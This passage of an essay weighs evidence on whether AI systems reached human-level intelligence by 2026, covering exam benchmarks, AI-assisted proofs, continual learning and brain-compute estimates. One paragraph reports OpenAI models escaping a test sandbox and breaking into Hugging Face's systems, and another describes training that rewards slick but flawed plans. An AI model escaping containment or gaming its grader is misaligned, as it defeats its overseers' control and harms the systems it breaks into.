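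Bayes' rule makes the point precise. Your new odds on a hypothesis are your old odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose you are 10% confident that a candidate understands law (odds of 1 to 9), and that anyone who does has a 90% chance of passing a bar exam. The candidate then passes. A person with no notes who doesn't understand law might have a 1% chance of passing, so the ratio is 90 and your confidence rises to about 91%. A machine that doesn't understand law but has taken in thousands of old exams and model answers might have a 60% chance, so the ratio is 1.5 and your confidence rises to only about 14%.

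The same exam result can be strong evidence about a person but weak evidence about a machine, so the premise about bias needs amending. Fairness requires applying the same rule of inference to both, but that rule can lead to different conclusions when our background knowledge about them differs.

By the same arithmetic, a machine would persuade a reasonable skeptic by solving a problem that nobody has ever solved, since it can't have stored the answer. If an intelligent system has a 10% chance of solving the problem and an unintelligent one has a 0.1% chance, success multiplies the odds that the machine is intelligent by 100, which raises a skeptic's confidence from 10% to about 92%. Solving a new problem is therefore much stronger evidence of intelligence than passing an old exam, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers, which are invented.

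The comparison with wax fruit also fits pre-training better than it fits reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pre-training rewards a network for reproducing what people wrote, which is rather like making fruit that looks right. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards correct answers, whether or not the working looks human, so it is closer to breeding fruit for its taste.

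Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any output could be good enough to persuade him by itself. He said no, because to him intelligence means doing something suitably similar to what we do. That definition is coherent, but it doesn't address the practical questions, since a machine that can do a lawyer's work will have the same effect on lawyers however it does the work.

A related complaint is that engineers know how language models work, since they designed them to predict the next token, while nobody knows how the brain works. But engineers designed only the training procedure, and training produced abilities that nobody can yet explain in detail, as Bergen admitted to Johnson.

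### Pigeons, news sites and balance sheets

*Nature* later published a short reply by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, who set out a longer version in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse the San Diego group of confusing success on particular tasks with general intelligence, and describe language models as increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations.

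Their first complaint is that developers can train on a benchmark, or on data very like it, and produce a system that performs worse in practice than its score suggests. They cite medical studies in which models became unstable after minor changes but stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing, which means the models must have been relying on something else. They add that chatbots have passed the Turing test by exploiting the gullibility of untrained judges. That is a fair criticism of the Turing-test tier, which was always the weakest part of the evidence, but it does not apply to the expert tier.

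They then argue that behavior is weak evidence of the process that produces it. In a 1964 experiment, researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that a pigeon can reason flexibly about people. In a 2025 study from Quattrociocchi and Capraro's own field, language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts even when told that the evidence was uncertain.

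This is good evidence that the models of 2025 handled uncertainty badly. But it is an odd reason to distrust behavioral evidence, because the researchers found the difference by examining behavior. They measured how confident each verdict was as well as whether it was right. The result supports testing more kinds of behavior, including what a system does when it should say it doesn't know. The four could accept that without giving up their argument.

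The economic part of the reply is the most outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to show that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and add that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. Since then, the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% to 41.3%. Low returns are also not strong evidence about intelligence, because a company that hired brilliant graduates would see low returns too if it gave them no desks, passwords or managers.

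They also had to account for the fact that, by the time they wrote, language models had produced correct proofs for some of the open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. They discounted these proofs for two reasons. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they held that the proofs came mostly from quickly searching existing techniques and recombining them. They also wrote that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

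### The proofs of November 2026

Many people had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859 and for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic-affiliated mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he and Claude had developed over about six weeks. VentureBeat reports that the proof filled some 175,000 files and also covers generalized Riemann hypotheses, which are related statements about a wider family of functions. A day later, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof.

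In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. This many solutions are less likely to be a fluke than the solution of one famous problem. Mathematicians also discuss these problems often, so the objection about obscurity doesn't apply.

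djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching faster than people do. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results. They made up a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

The point about recombining old techniques is harder to test. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, thought about it before the proof existed. In *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he imagined two ways AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis.

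An AI system might find a proof through a hidden connection between fields. There was already a hint of one in a chance conversation between the number theorist Hugh Montgomery, who had worked out a formula for how the zeros of Riemann's function are spaced, and the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognized the formula from the study of energy levels in atomic nuclei. A system that knows both subjects could notice the connection without such a conversation. Sanderson thought that a proof of this sort would show little about office work, because someone who finds AI disappointing as an editor doesn't need it to connect distant fields.

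The AI might instead have to build what Sanderson called a new mountain, a body of theory that changes how people think about a subject. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem connected two such mountains, elliptic curves and modular forms, which mathematicians had spent generations building. Sanderson said it would be surprising if an AI that could build such a theory had no effect on the rest of the economy.

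It is too soon to be sure which description fits. Alpöge's first release was Lean code without a conventional paper, and readable explanations were only beginning to appear in late November. But the standard that Quattrociocchi and colleagues apply seems too strict under either description. Most good human mathematics recombines existing techniques, and nobody concludes that mathematicians therefore lack intelligence. Solving 32 well-known open problems is very strong evidence that these systems do more than return what they have stored.

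People still did a good deal of the work. The Riemann proof came out of six weeks of collaboration, so the credit cannot all go to Claude, and people wrote much of the library on which such proofs depend. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland and others ran independent checks, which also confirmed that the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. According to VentureBeat, the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for the proposed definition of the Standard Model, and Astra led the detailed proof work.

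In other cases people did less. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. Claude wrote Anthropic's paper, which states that only AI readers had checked whether the formal statements matched the ordinary mathematical ones.

People still mostly chose the questions. Sanderson quotes a saying that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones come up with conjectures, and the greatest come up with definitions. Definitions are hard to train for because it can take so long to find out which ones are good. Évariste Galois, who died at twenty, had ideas about symmetry that grew into group theory. The academy of his day rejected his papers, and mathematicians took something like a century to settle on the value of the line of thought he belonged to, which is too long to wait for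 a reward in training.

Success in mathematics also does not show success elsewhere. Around 2023, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Sanderson whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark, and he was right. Students can train for the olympiad more than outsiders realize, and by 2024 a program could solve some of its geometry problems in seconds by brute force. The November results are a far greater achievement, but they come from the same field, which suits AI because a computer can check every step and a wrong attempt has almost no consequences.

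The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against the charge that language models only parrot their training data. They also put AI within reach of the superhuman tier, which the San Diego group had said no one should require. They are much weaker evidence against the charge that the models' abilities are uneven. Toby Walsh told Information Age in September that he would "eat my hat" if there weren't trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, and nothing that happened in November shows he was wrong.

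### Goals, bodies and data

Several objections concern things that people have and language models lack. The *Nature* comment answers these one by one, but the commenters at Daily Nous found most of the answers too quick.

Language models don't set their own goals, and they generally act only when a user gives them a task. Chen and colleagues grant this but deny that it matters. They say that if the Oracle of Delphi gave accurate answers only when questioned, it would still be intelligent. Will Conner objected that their argument overlooks a serious view that a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them flexibly.

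Later events have partly weakened Conner's objection. In July, as Fried recalls, OpenAI models in testing escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greg Brockman conceded in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the AI had done "very creative things" to get out. This behavior is alarming, but it also looks like forming new goals in a new situation. Astra's near-perfect run at ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to guess the aim of each game, suggests the same ability. People still start the process, so part of the objection stands, but an employee who never does anything without being told to might still be very intelligent.

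The weak version of the argument about bodies is that a mind needs arms and legs. The four reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Conner rightly protested that Hawking had a body and a lifetime of living in the world. A better version of the argument is that a generally intelligent system has to act, see what happens and adjust. A chatbot that only answers questions does little of this, but an agent does it constantly, because every command it runs returns a result that shapes its next step. This version was a strong objection to the chatbots of 2023, but it is a weak one to the agents of late 2026, at least for work on a computer.

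Another objection is that a language model needs an enormous amount of text, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of it. The four answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi found this unconvincing. She argued that the gap in data is so vast that children and language models must learn in different ways, since a baby recognizes a pattern and a language model learns through sheer quantity.

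The chess example shows that years of practice don't matter when judging how good a player is today. But if the slow master then took up bridge and needed another ten years, we would start to wonder about his general intelligence, however well he played chess. So it matters how quickly a finished system learns new things. Astra has done well in short games, where it needed about half as many actions as people. It does badly over months, because it keeps nothing from its work except its notes. Of the objections in this group, the lack of lasting learning is the one that developments in 2026 have done least to address.

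On errors, the four point out that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, and state their mistakes with confidence. That is true, but one commenter noted that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which parts of her subject she is shaky on, and you could check her mistakes against that warning. He wrote that a language model's errors are unpredictable. A checker such as Lean solves this for proofs because it rejects bad ones however sure the author felt, but most work has no such checker. The objection therefore still applies in law, medicine and management, though it concerns reliability, and many intelligent people are unreliable.

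### Has the definition moved?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse people who announce the arrival of AGI of quietly weakening the term. They say it originally meant robust competence across many environments, reliable performance in new situations, and autonomous pursuit of goals, and they cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition in support.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence helps those who deny that human-level AI exists less than they suppose. It requires success across a huge range of environments, which no list of exams can establish. But in the formula, the reward comes from the environment, so the agent has to be good at reaching goals but never has to choose them. The objection that current systems lack goals of their own therefore relies on a standard that isn't in the formula.

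The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out a different kind of shift, within the *Nature* comment itself. It defines general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, but later, when critics mention tasks that involve controlling a body, it dismisses their objection as "anthropocentric bias". This puzzled Story, since the definition was itself anthropocentric. The four could reply that moving a limb isn't a cognitive task. That may be right, but much skilled thinking, such as a surgeon's or a mechanic's, involves using the hands, and leaving it out makes the conclusion narrower than the comment's title suggests.

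*Turing cycles* objects that the comment argues for general intelligence but then calls it AGI, a name that many readers associate with superintelligence and the androids of science fiction. A reader can accept every step of the argument and come away believing a much stronger claim than it supports.

The strength of the argument depends on the definition of general intelligence. If it means matching the breadth and depth of an individual educated person at tasks done through a screen, with each task judged separately, the case was respectable in February and is strong now. If it means being able to replace that person for a year, including learning everything she would learn along the way, the case fails because current systems lack lasting learning. Chen and colleagues rightly say that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but these two definitions differ by much more than the exact placement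 of a threshold.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Press coverage of Astra's launch focused on a few words from Greg Brockman at a September 3 briefing for reporters, which outlets reported with different degrees of caution. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" and then that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that we are now in the AGI era. The quotation is accurate, but it should include "For me personally". Fried adds that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The summary above *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) omits the qualification and reports him as saying that Astra qualifies as AGI.

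Brockman was even vaguer about what he meant. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), he told reporters that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he had once expected.

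In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, Brockman expected a model to cross most people's threshold for human-level AI, but he wouldn't commit to whether it was the previous model, Astra, or the next one. This is close to the San Diego group's view that there are clear cases but no bright line. It is one man's impression, but it deserves some weight because Brockman had used Astra, and presumably related unreleased models, for longer than almost anyone.

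Jensen Huang's statement deserves less weight. His post of September 6 congratulated OpenAI and noted that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips, with 400,000 more on the way. In the text that Duprey (2026) reproduces in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*, the closest he comes to giving a reason is that the industry had gone from ChatGPT to Astra in four years. It was also his second such announcement of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that in March he had pointed to the success of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not NVIDIA. On a call with investors on August 26, he said that AI had reached AGI "for many tasks" and called such milestones "kind of senseless".

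Both men have money at stake. NVIDIA earned $89 billion from data centers in a single quarter, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Their financial interest is a reason to give their claims less weight, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. Sam Altman, who has the same interest as Brockman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before the launch, though he allowed that it was "sort of" here.

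Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the same outlet that she didn't believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. If she is right about the definitions, the same problem equally undermines confident claims that AGI has not arrived.

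## The argument that the means to build it already exist

Someone can doubt that any current system is a human-level mind and still believe that building one requires no further discoveries. One argument for this is that researchers already know the methods. Another is that computers can already do as much calculation as a brain. People who accept one argument don't always accept the other. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes an unusually bold version of the hardware argument but thinks the big laboratories are using the wrong methods.

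### Three ideas and no fourth

Bob McGrew told Sequoia Capital that progress toward AGI rests on three ideas: the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), pre-training at ever larger scale, and reasoning. He expected models to also get better at handling images, sound and computer screens, but he did not expect a fourth fundamental idea to emerge, even by 2035.

McGrew's evidence comes from 2020, when OpenAI had trained GPT-3 but not yet released it. He recalls that people there could already see the plan, which was to scale up pre-training to get to GPT-4, add other kinds of input until a model could operate a computer, and let models do more calculation before answering. Friends later asked him whether he had expected Anthropic's computer-using model. He had, because he had worked on the idea with its makers before they left OpenAI.

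A plan that people made in 2020 and that worked for the next five years is real evidence, though it is easier to remember the parts of a plan that worked. The plan has led to better models so far, but that doesn't show it leads all the way to human level. McGrew's claim was more careful than the interview's title. He said these were the ideas behind "more and more intelligence", and that by the 2030s the result might be AGI or might be something different.

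It is also unclear what would count as a fourth leg. If somebody gets models to learn on the job by adjusting the existing training methods, McGrew can fairly call that a refinement. If it takes a new learning rule, he should admit he was wrong. It would be good to settle this in advance, since almost any idea can look like a refinement afterward.

OpenAI's leaders have been less guarded. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. In April 2026 Greg Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about how far text models could go was over: "it is going to go to AGI". By "text models" he meant the whole GPT line, which also produces images and speech. OpenAI had just shut down its video generator, which used a different design, because it didn't have enough compute to pursue both. When Kantrowitz asked whether the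 company might miss something by concentrating on one design, Brockman said "absolutely, yes", so the decision was an informed bet.

The results since then, including the rise in Remote Labor Index scores and November's mathematical proofs, mostly support McGrew and Brockman. Outsiders can't confirm that the same three ideas produced these results, because Brockman declined to discuss Astra's architecture with Stratechery.

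Even if McGrew is right, it may take a long time to get from a known method to a working system. Brockman told Stratechery that in November 2015 OpenAI already had the idea of an AI that would work from screen pixels, a keyboard and a mouse. In his view, computer use only became good enough with Astra, nearly eleven years later. McGrew described a shorter delay, saying that everybody training OpenAI's first reasoning model knew it should be able to use tools while thinking, but that making this work took another six months. Many researchers doubt that the method is known at all, and most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

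### Learning that lasts

Critics who say an idea is missing usually name continual learning, since a model's parameters stay fixed however long it works. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient can't form new memories. The lack of continual learning was the first reason the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel gave for expecting human-level AI later than many people at the leading laboratories did. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

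Rich Sutton thinks the term "continual learning" is odd, since to him all learning is continual. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, he and Khurram Javed defend what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind or simulator inside it. Anything a system learns beforehand is therefore only an approximation that it has to keep correcting. If they are right, no amount of pre-training will remove the need to keep learning.

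The obvious solution is to keep training the model while people use it, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what the model had already learned. This happens because a network stores everything it has learned in the same set of parameters.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured this with invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained small open models on twenty such facts, one at a time, so each new fact went into parameters that earlier ones had already changed. Then they asked questions that required using the facts, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

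After training on a single repeated statement for each fact, the model answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46%. The original model answered 91% correctly when given the relevant fact in its prompt, though the marking was more lenient.

In a follow-up experiment, they found that whether a model remembered a fact depended on how they taught it later facts, with no clear effect from how they had taught the first one. Accuracy on the first fact was 44–48% when they taught the later facts with varied examples, but only 8–9% when they used repeated statements. Even when a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase that training had produced in the probability of the statement itself. At least some of the forgetting is therefore a failure to use information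 the model still has, which should be easier to fix than a complete loss.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and says he and his collaborators have the ideas to cure it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said continual learning may not be as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of 2026 left, the published research doesn't support Douglas's prediction. But O'Neill and colleagues tested models with only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a big laboratory may have better methods that it hasn't published.

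In one newer approach, a model edits its own parameters directly, without training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), researchers at six American universities gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to those parameters and its own marked answers, and let it run itself. The model found the cause of some of its failures and made an edit that raised its accuracy by 6.6 points on problems it had never seen. Smaller models in one family either made no edit or broke themselves. The result is striking, but one successful edit does not show that a model could keep improving steadily for a year.

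Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, is working on a world model, which predicts how a robot's actions will change its surroundings. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes how he and his colleagues let such a model adjust itself while planning, so that it can cope when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected. This would count as McGrew's fourth leg only if language models turn out to need it.

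### Notes in place of learning

Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores its memories in its parameters or in a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it learns from you and adapts. Current agents use the scratchpad. The model writes what it has learned to a file, and a program puts the relevant parts back into its input next time. Brockman said that people had thought two years earlier that models would need enormous inputs to manage long jobs, but that short inputs plus a scratchpad had gone "unreasonably far".

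There is good evidence that notes help models improve with experience. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave models with fixed parameters a memory that turned each episode of work into written rules. Two quite different models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded more often from trial to trial as the memory filled, while their success rates stayed level without it. All three researchers work for a company that sells memory systems, so independent replication would be useful.

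Notes can cause problems if a model can't tell when to ignore them. In an example from *Prosaic Continual Learning*, Claude ignored a stray note about apples, but the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always found a way to mention it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes memories that get worse as they grow, because stale and low-quality entries crowd out the useful ones. A good memory system therefore also needs a way to remove old or poor entries.

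Summaries lose information too. When an agent fills its context window, it commonly summarizes its history and continues from the summary. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), 36.8% of the knowledge remained after three rounds of summarization. That is about 72% retained per round, and at that rate less than 4% would remain after ten rounds. Consolidating the same kind of knowledge into the model's parameters preserved 80.4%.

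O'Neill and colleagues got much better results from the prompt than from the parameters, which seems to contradict this. But their prompt contained the original fact word for word, whereas summarizing rewrites everything each time. Notes work well when they preserve exactly what the model needs and the model can find it again.

The most direct comparison is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), in which researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere tested eight methods of updating one small model as its tasks changed. In one series, the model had to learn to use tools, then answer questions about finance, then about biology. A method that only rewrote the model's instructions improved its finance results by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only one method left the model at least as good as it started on all three subjects. It changed the model's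 parameters, using the model's previous version as a teacher.

Notes did better when the kind of work stayed the same. In a series of web application tasks, where each action changed the situation for the next, a model given a written playbook and a retrained model both did better than the unmodified model at every series length. Success still fell as the series got longer.

Byrnes raises a deeper objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* and the discussion below it. He considers a language model trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its input. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books, however many notes it made.

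His reason is the structure of the network. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it. To understand eigenvectors, you have to understand matrices and how to multiply them. A student who spends weeks on matrices changes her brain, so she already understands them when she gets to eigenvectors. A model with fixed parameters has to work through the whole chain of unfamiliar ideas again for every token it writes, and it has too few layers to do so. Writing notes for itself doesn't help, because the notes are more text about things it doesn't understand.

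Other participants replied that a model can write an explanation that its first few layers can absorb quickly, much as a good teacher finds the right analogy, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations for itself. Nobody has done the linear algebra experiment, so the disagreement remains unresolved. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be a partial test, because it would count against Byrnes's prediction if it rests on new theory that Claude built up in stages.

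The best reply to Byrnes is that most work doesn't require anything like the invention of linear algebra. An accountant who joins a new firm has to learn its software, clients and odd practices, but the concepts of accounting stay the same. Good notes can cover much of what the accountant has to learn. Notes are much less adequate for becoming an expert in a subject that barely appears in the training data, which scientists at the edge of their field regularly have to do.

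### Little data and no answer key

Joscha Bach, who objects to how much text language models need for training, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human and wouldn't need vast computing power for the simplest query. That standard is above human level, and an inefficient method can still work. Inefficiency is an obstacle only where the data doesn't exist, as with the habits of one particular office. O'Neill and colleagues needed 24 examples to teach a model a single fact in a usable form, while you could tell a new coworker once.

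Ben Goertzel has long held that language models can be only part of a human-level AI. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027* reported him saying in 2024 that they display knowledge without genuinely understanding it, and that they would have to be one component in a larger system, such as the one he was building. After trying Astra in September 2026, he told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

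That objection is less serious than it sounds, because a system that can do what Goertzel can do, only faster, would be at or above human level for most purposes. But Goertzel was there to decide what was worth doing, and the mathematicians who worked with AI in November largely decided that for themselves too.

A more serious obstacle is that much valuable work has no answer key, so reinforcement learning can go wrong. Suppose you train a model to write business plans, and another model marks them. A sound plan passes 70% of the time, but a slick plan with a hidden flaw passes 80% of the time. Training will then make the plans slicker and less sound, and more compute will speed this up. The Berkeley comparison found that online reinforcement learning was the best method for updating facts that had changed, but that it was sensitive to errors in the reward.

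McGrew expects skill at checkable subjects to carry over to other subjects, but he makes an exception for a model's personality, which he calls a "thick" problem. Getting it right takes a lot of effort from people who understand human nature, and there is no rule that more compute improves it. He doesn't explain why managing a team or judging a business plan should be more like mathematics than like personality.

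Skill at tasks with a simple answer key seems to carry over partly to tasks without one. Astra did much better on FrontierMath than on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which people judge. Within weeks, Fable 5.2 roughly doubled Astra's score on those projects, so companies are finding ways to improve models at such work.

Brockman described one of these ways to Kantrowitz. OpenAI's models were winning programming contests in 2025 but had no exposure to the messy code of real companies. A team listed the gaps and built training environments that reproduced these conditions, including awkward interruptions. Byrnes thinks this approach shows what is missing. To get a language model to run a restaurant, he expects engineers to collect many emails from successful restaurant owners or build a simulated restaurant for practice, though no human owner has ever needed either.

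If every occupation needs a project like that, then the means to build human-level AI exist in roughly the way that the means to map the ocean floor exist. The method is known, but applying it everywhere would take a lot of work. AI systems might do much of this work themselves, which would shorten it considerably.

### How much calculation a brain does

The hardware argument is older than language models. The roboticist Hans Moravec and, later, Ray Kurzweil estimated how many calculations per second it would take to do what the brain does, then worked out when computers would reach that speed.

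Moravec started with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that begins to process what we see. He assumed its job is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10⁹ calculations per second. Then he scaled that figure up to the whole brain. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil scaled up from models of several brain regions and chose 10¹⁶ calculations per second as a cautious figure.

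In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and compared several ways of estimating the computing power needed to match the human brain. The method he trusts most is based on the number of signals passing between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second, so the brain's synapses together carry between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

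The result of that calculation could be off by a factor of 10,000, though no single number in it is wildly uncertain. The count of synapses could be off by a factor of 10, the firing rate by another 10, and the operations per signal by 100, and these errors multiply.

Starting from the retina gives an even wider range. The brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether you compare them by weight, volume, number of neurons or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by that ratio gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different light. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

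Carlsmith also looked for an upper limit in physics. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a perfectly efficient computer running on about 20 watts, as the brain does, could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary operations per second. This isn't a strict limit for the brain, which may calculate in ways that erase fewer bits than a chip would.

The more basic reason the estimates vary so widely is that nobody knows which biological details matter. If a neuron is a simple switch, the low figures are about right. If a computer has to reproduce complicated processing in each neuron's branches, one detailed model implies about 10²¹ FLOP per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10%.

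He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks would be enough to build a similar bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Thirty years of thought

At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a person's brain does roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds). Training a language model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about six times as much.

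NVIDIA's B200, a current chip, peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Training runs might average 40% of that, or 8 × 10¹⁴, so on this estimate one chip is nearly as fast as the brain and would need about forty years to do thirty years of the brain's work.

OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it used for Astra, but Brockman told Stratechery that the run used more than 100,000 chips. If they were similar to the B200 and ran for a hundred days, the total was about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or as much computation as seven hundred human brains do from birth to age thirty. The chip type and duration are guesses, so the true total could easily be several times higher or lower. The comparison with human lifetimes depends even more on the estimate of the brain's computation, as the table shows.

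| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Thirty years of it (FLOP) | Time on one chip | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 5 months | 2 minutes |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 40 years | 3.5 hours |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 4,000 years | 2 weeks |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 40 million years | 400 years |

The biggest laboratories already have more than enough hardware to match thirty years of a brain's activity if matching a brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, the range Carlsmith prefers. They don't have enough if it takes 10²¹, which he thinks unlikely.

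A fair objection is that the table leaves out the calculation evolution did over hundreds of millions of years in shaping the brain a baby is born with. But evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome. Three billion letters of DNA at two bits each is 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes, which is far too little to specify 10¹⁴ synapses one by one. Most of what an adult knows must therefore come from learning. Evolution may well have supplied an extremely good way of learning, but nobody knows how to write that method down.

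### A mind on a gaming card

Byrnes takes the hardware argument further than Carlsmith does. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, he narrows the estimate of signals across synapses to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ per second, and treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090, a consumer gaming graphics card, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

In 2025 Byrnes added an argument about the program that the brain runs. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about a hundred million repeating units with broadly the same structure, and Byrnes believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building the brain have to fit in the genome, and humans separated from chimpanzees too recently for much new machinery to have evolved. Yet with this one design humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of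 which had helped their ancestors survive on the savanna. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that language models lack it and rely instead on enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

He expects that once somebody finds this core, one gaming graphics card will be enough to run a human-level mind at human speed, and even to train it. He guesses that training would take a thousandth of the compute companies used for language models in 2022.

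Byrnes's claim about running such a mind is easier to defend than his claim about training one. At his upper bound for the brain's computation, thirty years of brain activity is about 10²³ FLOP, which would take one RTX 4090 about 36 years. He expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks, which at the upper bound would require nearly a thousand cards. To train on one card in that time, the true figure has to be far below his upper bound. It may be, since he calls the bound very conservative, but relying on this makes the training forecast much more speculative than the comparison of the card's speed with the brain's.

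A computer also needs more than the ability to calculate. A reader of Byrnes's estimate objected that signals in the brain are sparse, with most connections silent at any moment, and that graphics cards handle neural circuits very differently. For example, storing just one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes of memory, and an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. Byrnes has to assume that most of that detail is redundant.

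Another weakness of his claim about a simple core is that a short description can take a very long time to unfold. The genome builds a brain with the help of cells, chemistry and years of growth in a world full of other people, and an engineer would have to replace whatever part of this turns out to matter. The argument still has some force, because the brain proves that a learning system can be far more efficient than a language model. But the brain's existence is much weaker evidence about how hard such a system is to find.

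### Enough hardware, no program

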